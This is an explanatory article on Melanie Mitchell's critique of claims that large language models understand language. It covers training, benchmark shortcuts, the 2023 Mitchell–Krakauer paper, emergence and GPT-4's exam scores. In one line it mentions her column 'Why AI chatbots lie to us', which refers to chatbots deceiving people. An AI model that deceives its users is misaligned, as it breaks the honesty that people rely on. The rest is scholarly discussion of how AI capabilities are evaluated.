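# Melanie Mitchell on whether large language models understand: her arguments and tests since 2022

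## Melanie Mitchell and the argument over language models

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, who studies how people and machines form abstract concepts and make analogies. Since late 2022 she has been a prominent public critic of the claim that large language models understand language or are close to human-level intelligence. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word-piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first such chatbot that the general public could easily use.

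The fluency of chatbots changed the minds of some researchers who had built the field. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views and thought such systems were already very close to being more intelligent than people. Yoshua Bengio, like Hinton a winner of the Turing Award, wrote that superintelligent AI looked closer than most people had expected a year before. Mitchell (2023) quoted both men in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, a column for *Science*, and replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. She did not find such evidence in chatbots' conversation or exam results.

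Researchers were already divided before Hinton spoke. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language software. The survey asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed were not saying that any existing model understood anything.

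### Career and writings

Mitchell earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Her dissertation described Copycat, a program that makes analogies between short strings of letters. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, she joined the Santa Fe Institute in 1992, later spent a year at Los Alamos National Laboratory and sixteen years as a professor at Portland State University, and returned to Santa Fe as a professor in 2020.

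Mitchell spent part of that career on genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by imitating variation and natural selection. She came to value negative results while working in that field. She and a fellow student designed an experiment to confirm their adviser's widely published hypothesis. It did not, and they published a series of papers about why. As a postdoctoral researcher, she tried to replicate a study by one of her scientific heroes and could not. She tells both stories in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and says the failed replication was one of the origins of her most influential work.

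The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* each picked her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) as one of the five best about AI. In the book she recounts a meeting at Google where Hofstadter told about twenty engineers that he was terrified. Mitchell made a more specific criticism of the technology in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), describing neural networks as very good at certain tasks but very bad at carrying what they had learned from one kind of situation to another. She was already judging AI by this ability, which she regards as the essence of analogy, before ChatGPT existed.

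Her main writings on the question since then are these:

- **2022–2023:** the paper with David Krakauer, also of the Santa Fe Institute, on what it would mean for an LLM to understand. It appeared as a preprint in October 2022 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023.
- **July 2023 to July 2025:** seven columns for *Science*. They are *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (July 2023), *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (November 2023), *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (March 2024), *The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence* (August 2024), *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (November 2024), *Artificial intelligence learns to reason* (March 2025) and *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (July 2025).
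- **Throughout:** a newsletter on the platform Substack that shares its title with the 2019 book. There Mitchell responds to new models and papers, as in a December 2024 post on whether OpenAI had "solved" abstract reasoning.
- **4 December 2025:** a keynote lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning. Mitchell (2025), in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, urged AI researchers to borrow their methods from the study of babies and animals.
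- **8 June 2026:** The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, her essay on the unevenness of what these systems can do.

Besides writing essays, Mitchell runs experiments. She lists papers with students and colleagues from 2023 onwards, including two that NeurIPS accepted for its 2026 meeting.

### How engineers train a language model

A neural network is a program loosely inspired by the brain. It has layers of simple units, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. The strengths of the connections between units are called the network's parameters, or weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them.

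Training begins with raw text, such as web pages, books and transcripts of videos. The training program feeds the network a passage with the last word missing, and the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Mitchell's example in The Yale Review is "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". A good model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability here and "grapes" a very low one. The program then calculates a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so it is much larger when the network gave the correct word a low probability. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the penalty, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce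 it, and the process repeats with another passage.

Nobody in the dispute contests this description, but they disagree about what a network must learn in order to predict well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting text about the world well requires a model of the world, including people's hopes and motives, and that training produces one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that training on language alone would never bring a system near human intelligence. Mitchell and Krakauer call the trained network a complex statistical model of how words and phrases correlate, but they leave open whether such a model might amount to something like human concepts.

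Training on prediction alone does not produce a useful chatbot, so companies next train the model on conversations and instructions, and then on human judgements. Workers pick the best of several responses to the same request, and the company uses many thousands of these choices to push the model towards responses that people prefer. This training teaches it to be friendly, to refuse dangerous requests and to make things up less often. Mitchell concludes that ChatGPT and its rivals are no longer simply language models, which makes the old jibe "autocomplete on steroids" an outdated description of how companies build them.

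In 2022 researchers found that an LLM gave better answers to logic and arithmetic problems if the prompt included worked examples or asked it to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of a line of "reasoning models", which write out such steps, the "chain of thought", without being asked. Mitchell explained how such models are trained in her March 2025 column, which *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes at length. Engineers start with an ordinary LLM (the Chinese company DeepSeek used its own V3) and train it again to produce chains of thought. Commonly, they give the model a problem with a known answer, let it write its steps, and adjust the weights to favour chains that end in the correct answer. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

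The finished model does far more computation per question than an ordinary LLM. It may produce hundreds or thousands of steps, most of which the user never sees. Some systems generate many chains and use a second model to pick the best, or search ahead through possibilities as a chess program does.

### The Eliza effect and the turn to benchmarks

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by filling in sentence templates. Some of the people who typed to it felt that it understood and sympathised with them. Researchers now use "the Eliza effect" to describe people's tendency to credit machines with understanding and intentions at the slightest sign of humanlike language or behaviour. Modern chatbots show much stronger signs, and they call themselves "I".

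If people attributed a mind to ELIZA's templates, their impression that ChatGPT understands them is weak evidence that it does. The ELIZA effect undermines only this kind of evidence, and does not show that ChatGPT resembles ELIZA inside. In a *Nature* commentary reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues warn against the opposite error, anthropocentric bias, which is the habit of judging machines by standards that favour humans.

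Researchers show a milder version of the Eliza problem when they name their own programs. Mitchell likes to cite a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who called such names "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved, and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it understands.

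The obvious remedy for unreliable impressions is a test, and the standard test in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of items that researchers use to score and compare systems. GSM-8K has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of math problems from undergraduate to research level. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. Conferences consider benchmark scores when deciding which papers to accept, and companies cite them when announcing new models.

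Mitchell and Krakauer also see wishful naming in benchmarks for "general language understanding", "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning". In one typical task, the system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Calling this a test of understanding assumes that only a reader who understands the sentences could do it reliably. That is a fair assumption about people, but Mitchell thinks someone has to show that it also holds for a machine trained on much of the internet.

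### Artificial general intelligence

The scores matter so much because people read them as progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AI researchers have had this ambition since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do "any work that a man can do". Mitchell told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that the term AGI became popular only in the late 1990s and early 2000s, among computer scientists who felt their field had narrowed. They were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else.

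Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Science Friday presents this definition alongside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company knows how to build AGI as people have "traditionally understood it". Hassabis's definition is much weaker than Simon's, because "cognitive" excludes physical tasks such as mending a pipe and "pretty much any" allows exceptions.

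In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) wrote that AI researchers hotly dispute what "AGI" means, and even whether it means anything coherent, while companies and governments base large decisions on it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and argues that definitions of AGI look technical but contain choices about which abilities people value. Chen, Danks and their colleagues think the confusion can be cleared up, and that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist. Their disagreement with Mitchell is therefore partly about words, but also about how far a good test result can be trusted as a sign of a general ability.

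### What Mitchell grants and what she disputes

Mitchell accepts that the systems work. In the 2026 essay she credits them with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and major improvements in weather prediction. Asked about reasoning models for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), she began, "Number one: It works. It improves things." Her assessment is more favorable than in 2022, when she and Krakauer credited LLMs with only "limited sparks" of the abilities that make up human understanding.

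Mitchell objects to inferring a general ability from a high test score. The test questions may have been in the model's training data. The model may also exploit an accidental pattern in the questions, or fail when someone rewords a question it has just answered correctly. Until researchers rule these out, she argues, a score shows little beyond how well the model does on that test. She sometimes claims more than this, as in the 2026 essay, where she also attributes the models' odd errors to their lack of a body and of drives of their own, a causal theory that no benchmark result could establish.

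Colleagues have called her an "AI skeptic" and an "AI denier" for this. She objects to both labels because she considers doubting a hypothesis an ordinary part of science. She also objects to being told that negative results are not worth publishing because the models improve so fast. Her critics have a point about speed, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures in one model may not carry over to the newest. The same caution applies to a model's successes if nobody has checked how it achieved them.

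Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, argues instead that it is more productive to ask what the models can do than to explain their successes away. In May 2026 one of his company's reasoning models had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Mitchell partly agrees. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists use without knowing what statistical associations it relies on. Likewise, whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the machine found it. But she worries about work where answers are harder to check, such as diagnosing a disease or caring for an elderly person. She told Quanta Magazine that in such work a system has to be right "for the right reason" before people can trust it.

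## What "understanding" means in the 2023 paper with David Krakauer

Asking whether a machine is right for the right reason requires some idea of what the right reason would be. Mitchell had tried to supply that idea in her paper with Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist and president of the Santa Fe Institute.

Mitchell and Krakauer write that, until recently, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Software that recognises faces does not understand that a face is part of a body, or what it means to "face" an unpleasant situation, and its unpredictable mistakes were evidence of this. Because of LLMs, some researchers then came to believe that machines could understand language, and with it the world that language describes. Mitchell and Krakauer present both sides' arguments before giving their own account of human understanding.

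### Meaning as a web of relations

Mitchell and Krakauer quote Blaise Agüera y Arcas as one of those who believe that language models understand. He is a Google researcher who had long conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), he argued that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". In his view, a concept is a pattern of correlation, association and generalisation, and a network can learn such patterns from text just as a brain learns them from sight and touch.

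Blaise Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke. When he asked what broke, LaMDA said the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball and it broke, LaMDA said the violin. LaMDA couldn't have relied on word order, since the broken object comes last in one sentence and first in the other. He also quotes Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She had built her sense of colour from language and her remaining senses, and few people would call it fake.

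Agüera y Arcas admits that LaMDA was making things up when it named Crete as its favourite island. But he saw no way to tell real understanding from fake, and proposed dropping the idea of fake understanding until someone finds one. His conversations with LaMDA are weak evidence. He chose them himself and, as he points out, the web is full of stories about things breaking, which is how a sceptic would explain LaMDA's answers. His challenge to say how real understanding differs from fake is harder to dismiss.

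Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, made a more careful case. They start with the example of a postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know the word without having considered all these objects, so acquaintance with the objects can't fix its meaning. Something is a stamp because of how it relates to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these relations the word's conceptual role. The equation *f* = *ma* similarly relates force, mass and acceleration to one another, and people can think usefully about force without knowing what it ultimately is.

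If meaning lies largely in such relations, a model might recover much of it from text. The people who wrote the text had concepts, and their writing retains traces of how those concepts fit together, much as the moon's movements contain enough information to work out a theory of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that LLMs capture human concepts perfectly. They treat a word's link to objects as one part of its role, important for some words and absent for others. They also argue that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine what a word means in that model, because its training task and design are not enough to settle this.

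### Form without meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. The octopus could not pick out a coconut, however well it used the word "coconut", because it has never connected the word with a thing. More eavesdropping would not help, because the octopus would only learn to connect words with other words.

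Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. An LLM can use the word, but it has no body and has never felt a tickle, and understanding one means connecting the word with a sensation. Browning and LeCun, whose essay Mitchell and Krakauer also quote, considered language-trained systems "doomed to a shallow understanding". The phrase implies some understanding, so they differ from the believers about how much an LLM can understand. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik rejected the question because she thought intelligence and agency were "the wrong categories" for an LLM, which stores human knowledge in compressed form and is more like a library or an encyclopedia than someone who has read one.

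The octopus argument works well for words such as "coconut" but poorly for words such as "justice" or "prime number", which no one learns by having the thing pointed out. Philosophers have also questioned whether each speaker needs a personal connection to what a word refers to. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Mandelkern and Linzen with suggesting that LLMs, trained on what such communities have written, may inherit reference in much the same way. Neither reply shows that a model can know what being tickled feels like. The sceptics' point therefore holds for sensations, but not for most of what people use language to discuss.

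### How the researchers split

Mitchell and Krakauer used the 51% to 49% result of the 2022 survey to show how evenly the field was divided. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked whether people agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with "enough data and computational resources", "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer wrongly attach the result to all 480 people who completed the survey. The published percentages cover only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, and they leave out anyone who declined to take a side. The 51% therefore represents at most 167 people, from a field where some 6,300 researchers met the same publication requirement.

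The sample also overrepresented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Of the respondents in the United States, 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, so a more representative sample might well have produced a majority against. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other sensory data, which suggests that many doubters were worried about the models' lack of connection to the world and not about neural networks as such. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure understanding, even in principle.

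Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer based on how they thought the field should use the word. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model does and still give opposite answers. Researchers have not settled on a meaning since. Keyon Vafa said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there was "definitely no consensus" about what it would mean for something to understand. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

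### What BERT had learned

Those who believe language models understand could also cite Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that by 2022 often equalled or beat people on standard tests of language understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer answer by describing how BERT, a smaller model Google released in 2018, performed on a test called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task.

Each item in the test gives a short argument and two statements, and the task is to pick the statement that makes the argument work. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The correct statement is that grand theft auto is a felony, and the other is that it is not. If it were not a felony, the example of the car thief would be irrelevant to whether felons should vote. Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who built the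 test, ran some simple neural networks on it and concluded in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that nobody could solve it just by looking at which words occur.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised when BERT's best run scored 77% at choosing the right one of two statements. People without training averaged 79.8%, and guessing gives 50%. Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was using words in the statements as cues, so for each word they counted the items in which it appeared in only one statement. The word "not" did so in 64% of items, and the statement containing it was right in 61% of those. A program that picked the statement with "not" in those items and guessed in the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the items reserved for testing, the same rule would score only about 52%.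 BERT must therefore have combined many weak cues rather than relying on "not" alone.

Niven and Kao then removed the arguments and gave BERT only the pairs of statements. Nobody could solve the task by reasoning without the arguments, yet BERT's best run still scored 71%. Restoring only the argument's reason raised the best score to 75%, and restoring only the claim raised it to 73%. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71 and concluded that cues explained all of BERT's 77%. That sum is rough, because each figure is the best of many runs and gains from separate set-ups need not add up.

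Their last experiment is more convincing. For every item, they added a copy with the claim reversed, which also reverses the right answer. In one original item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it, and the right statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right statement is that all other search engines do redirect to Google. Each statement is now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone can't identify the right answer. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the new set and never exceeded 53%.

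Researchers call this a shortcut, an accidental pattern in the test items that yields right answers without the ability the test is supposed to measure. People taking the test usually do not notice such patterns. Habernal and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts in 2018, when they analysed the programs entered in a competition on their test. The experiment proves that a system that follows no arguments can score close to humans. Later models may work differently, since BERT was tiny by their standards and learned the task from 1,210 examples.

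Mitchell and Krakauer argue that if a model as small as BERT could find patterns that nobody had meant to put in the test, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can find far more. They think it possible that *any* test will contain subtle correlations that would let such a model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. They give examples of shortcuts in existing tests but no evidence that all tests have them.

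### Concepts, causes and compression

Mitchell and Krakauer concede that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. They say it rests on concepts, which they describe as "internal mental models of external categories, situations, and events" and of one's own inner states. Krakauer gave an example in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023). Someone who hears that a trolley is rolling downhill towards a cat forms a small physical model of the scene, which underlies the words, and may ask whether the surface is smooth or what kind of wheels the trolley has.

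Such models let people predict what will happen in unfamiliar circumstances, draw analogies, work out what would have happened if things had been different, test a guess by intervening, and explain themselves to others. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from limited signs of them in the largest LLMs. They granted that LLMs had mastered what other researchers call formal competence, the ability to produce fluent, grammatical language. But they thought LLMs lacked functional competence, the ability to use language reliably to deal with the world.

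They compare the growth of human understanding to the history of astronomy. In the second century Ptolemy described a planet's path with a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one. With well-chosen circles the scheme predicted the planets' positions quite well. Kepler replaced the circles with a single ellipse for each planet. Newton then showed why the paths are ellipses: every body attracts every other with a force

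*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same short law covers moons, comets and falling stones. It also answers questions that Ptolemy's circles cannot, such as what would happen to the earth's orbit if the sun were twice as heavy.

Mitchell and Krakauer conclude from this that human understanding needs little data, uses simple models, makes causes clear, and comes with a strong intuition for mechanism. An LLM looks more like Ptolemy's scheme with billions of adjustable circles. But their standard is also a problem for people. They mention the old complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate without giving them conceptual understanding. If so, people have built one of their most successful theories without the kind of understanding that is supposed to be distinctively human.

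### Three questions and a larger zoo

Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the dispute to three questions:

- Is it a category error to speak of an LLM understanding anything, because it links words to other words where people link words to physical, social and mental experience?
- Do LLMs, or will their successors, form something like the rich mental models that people have, even without physical experience, and do the models get better as the networks grow?
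- If LLMs do not form such concepts, can correlation on an enormous scale do the same work, or even support kinds of reasoning that people are incapable of?

Each question calls for a different kind of answer. No experiment can settle whether talk of understanding is a category error, because that depends on what the word means. Whether networks contain humanlike concepts is a question about their internal workings. The question about correlation concerns results, and if the answer is yes, the word "shortcut" is hard to apply. A pattern that gives the right answer on one badly made test is spurious, but Mitchell and Krakauer ask why it should be called spurious if it goes on giving right answers wherever a person's understanding would.

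That difficulty is one reason why Mitchell and Krakauer end without a verdict. Another is that the tests come from psychology, where researchers can assume a good deal about how the person taking them thinks, and they can't assume the same about an LLM. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts". Their examples include AlphaFold and AlphaZero, which seems to bring an alien sort of intuition to chess. They expect different modes to suit different problems, with LLMs doing best on those that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge and people doing best on those where little is known but causes are clear.

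The idea of a zoo fits the evidence better than a plain yes or no, since it allows a system to be superhuman at one thing and unreliable at another. The division of labour fits later evidence less well, because Mitchell has since credited AI systems with helping to solve long-standing mathematical problems, whose answers were not in the historical record.

### Whether the definition decides the matter

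If the marks of human understanding are requirements, LLMs fail the one about learning from few data, because they are trained on terabytes of text. But that requirement concerns how a system came to understand something, and a student who needs ten years to learn calculus may understand it perfectly well at the end. Agüera y Arcas suggests that evolution may have built a great deal of knowledge about the world into the brain, in which case the comparison undercounts what people start with. Nothing in the training method prevents an LLM from meeting the requirements for a sparing model and clear causes, and Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether LLMs meet them.

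The account also overstates how well people understand, because it uses Newton as the standard. Most people could not derive an ellipse from the law of gravity, and they get through the day on rules of thumb. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, make the related point about cognitive tests that people constantly make formal errors, yet nobody concludes that they cannot think. A fair test would compare an LLM's failures with those of ordinary people on the same questions.

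Krakauer did not use the definition to deny LLMs every kind of understanding. Six days after the paper came out, Nautilus asked him whether GPT-4 really understands what people say, and he answered "Yes and no." He thought LLMs could manage understanding in the sense of coordination, as when he asks for a spoon and someone passes it. He thought they probably lacked constructive understanding, a more demanding kind that lets a student who has learned some calculus apply it to a problem the teacher has not yet mentioned. AI systems have since reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has new problems each year, so his answer is out of date for mathematics if judged by results. Krakauer would have a reply, because he also cared how the work gets done, and said that a car moves faster than a person but no one would say that it runs faster.

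Krakauer was firmer in the interview than in the paper, which treats the matter as unsettled. He said GPT-4 "doesn't have a physics model", though he allowed that one might be implicit in its data without the system using it. He gave no experiment to support the claim.

### What could count as evidence

Van Dijk and colleagues think the search for "real" understanding is a mistake. They argue that critics of LLMs often appeal to it without explaining it, and rely on John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, and people outside the room think someone inside understands Chinese. If a fluent speaker took his place, the people outside would notice no difference, because they can observe only the answers, just as we can observe other people's behavior but not their minds.

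Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that to say someone understands is to adopt a useful model of them. When a man runs towards a bus stop, we suppose that he wants to catch the bus, and we can then predict that he will wave to the driver without knowing anything about his neurons. Talking about what an LLM knows or has confused can be useful in the same way, such as when explaining an error or phrasing the next request. They accept that scientists may have other needs, since a description that helps a user may fit badly with what researchers know about brains or networks.

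The reply works better against Bender and Koller than against Mitchell and Krakauer, who do say, if loosely, what they mean by understanding. It also doesn't address Mitchell's practical worry. Supposing that the man wants the bus is useful only because it helps us predict what he does. If a model solves a problem and then fails when someone rewords it, supposing that it understood the problem led us to predict wrongly. A pragmatist still needs tests that show when we can rely on that supposition.

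The claim that only behaviour is observable is also weaker for machines than for people, because researchers can record and alter everything inside a network. Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), show why this might matter with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the time in a table of past measurements. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The table gets 83% of the test questions right and the equation, which ignores air resistance, only 76%. The equation represents how distance depends on time, so someone who thinks understanding depends on what is inside a program will prefer it, while someone who equates understanding with good performance must prefer the table.

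A new question can distinguish the two programs without anyone looking inside them. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, the equation gives 30.6 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives no answer. Niven and Kao used a similar test when they reversed the claims, and BERT's score collapsed. Mitchell and Krakauer's worry that correlations might pass any test is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds, because researchers can find a particular shortcut, remove it and test the model again. If the model still performs well after every such change, a hidden shortcut and understanding would predict the same behaviour, and only examining the network's insides could tell them apart.

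### More with less

Mitchell and David Krakauer moved towards that kind of evidence in a later paper with the neuroscientist John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), published in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026, examines the claim that new abilities "emerge" as language models grow. In one well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Many AI researchers call such a jump emergence, but Mitchell and the Krakauers think a jump in scores is neither necessary nor enough for it.

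They take their meaning of emergence from physics. A fluid consists of molecules, but an engineer can predict its flow from bulk properties such as pressure, which is a far shorter description than one that tracks every molecule. By analogy, an LLM has an emergent capability only if the network has formed a compressed description of its subject and uses it to perform the task. Test scores alone cannot show this, particularly when developers have deliberately trained knowledge into the system. A sudden rise in scores isn't enough either, because a large program that works only once its last piece is in place will also improve suddenly.

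They then distinguish capability from intelligence. A pocket calculator is extremely capable but not at all intelligent, because it can't turn its method for one problem into a method for another. A mathematician does "more with less". For example, the inverse-square form of Newton's law of gravitation also describes electric charges and how sound fades with distance, so a person who sees the analogy gets several theories from one. They conclude that LLMs show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven.

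Asking whether a model compresses what it knows improves on the 2023 paper because it turns a vague description of human understanding into something researchers can look for. The added expectation that intelligence should use little energy is less helpful, since a network's energy use doesn't show what it has grasped. Its overall size doesn't show whether it understands either, because a huge, untidy network could contain a compact model of one subject.

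Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is roughly what researchers find. Their best evidence is grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to handle new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens. The network has apparently replaced a long list of cases with a short rule.

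Beckmann and Queloz also describe a pattern of activity inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When researchers forced this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge, so the pattern affects what the model writes. They count this as conceptual understanding, and cite Mitchell and Krakauer's remark that concepts are the units of human understanding. But Mitchell and Krakauer meant concepts that model causes in the world. A pattern can cause the model to talk about a bridge without representing what holds the bridge up. Experiments that look for a representation of a game board or a street map inside a network come closer to testing whether it has the kind of concept Mitchell and Krakauer meant.

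Beckmann and Queloz find memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb alongside the compact mechanisms, often in the same model. Krakauer and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple cases. These findings are compatible because a model may use a short rule for one kind of problem and many special cases for another. Its score on a test that mixes the two kinds will not show which problems it solved with a short rule.

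## Did ChatGPT and GPT-4 really pass professional exams?

Professional exams are mixed tests of this sort, and in early 2023 they provided some of the most widely reported evidence that LLMs were catching up with people. Christian Terwiesch gave ChatGPT questions from his final exam at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and estimated that it would have earned a B to B- (*Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, 2023). In March OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had scored in the top 10% on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates normally have to pass before they can practise. Mitchell argued that such scores do not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

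### ChatGPT's marks at Wharton

Terwiesch teaches operations management, which is about running factories and services efficiently. He pasted in exam questions exactly as he had written them for his students and marked the answers himself.

One question describes a plant that turns iron ore into briquettes in seven steps and asks for the bottleneck, the step with the lowest capacity. Four steps have stated capacities of 60, 55, 62.5 and 59 tons an hour, and three briquetting machines handle 27.5 tons an hour each, or 82.5 together. The student has to calculate the capacities of the two reactors. The first holds 14 tons for 15 minutes, so it can process 56 tons an hour. The second holds 200 tons for four hours, so it can process 50, which makes it the bottleneck. ChatGPT gave this answer and explained it correctly, and Terwiesch awarded it an A+.

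ChatGPT got another A+ for working out how much stock an antique painting shop needs. The shop sells paintings at four times what it paid for them, and its founders want revenue of $3,000,000 a year and expect to turn over their stock 1.5 times a year. Paintings that sell for $3,000,000 cost the shop $750,000, and dividing that by 1.5 gives $500,000. ChatGPT avoided the careless mistake of dividing the revenue, rather than the cost, by 1.5.

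ChatGPT did worse on a question about a cranberry plant that handles wet and dry berries differently. It correctly named the dryer, which can take 600 barrels an hour, as the bottleneck. But it also calculated that the station where trucks unload could handle only 300 barrels an hour, which would make that station the bottleneck. The correct figure is 2,812.5, because there are five docks and each unloads a 75-barrel truck in eight minutes. ChatGPT also ignored the split between wet and dry berries. Terwiesch thought the answer deserved a C at best, and no better than a B- after he gave ChatGPT a hint.

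A question about a voting kiosk went wrong altogether. Ten voters an hour arrive at random, and they spend five minutes each at the kiosk on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. ChatGPT worked out that the kiosk would be busy for 50 minutes in every hour, then gave those 50 minutes as the average wait. The standard formula for such a queue is

*W* = *λ*(*m*² + *s*²) / 2(1 − *λm*),

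where *λ* is the number of arrivals per minute (here 1/6), *m* is the average time at the kiosk and *s* is its standard deviation. The average wait is 25 minutes.

The B to B- was one teacher's estimate, based on a few answers he knew a machine had written. News reports presented it as a bigger achievement. Nord University's *ChatGPT* quotes Mitchell's response, "No, Bloomberg News, ChatGPT did not get an MBA." She added that it had not even passed an exam, which is literally true, since Terwiesch had used only some of his questions.

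### GPT-4's scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers many more exams, including the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use to select graduate students, and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which high-school students take in university-level subjects. OpenAI used past papers and commercial practice tests, and hired contractors to mark the formal essays. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams. The percentile is the share of human test-takers who scored lower.

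| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 (about 10th) |
| GRE verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| GRE quantitative | 163 of 170 (about 80th) | 147 (about 25th) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| AP Biology | 5 of 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
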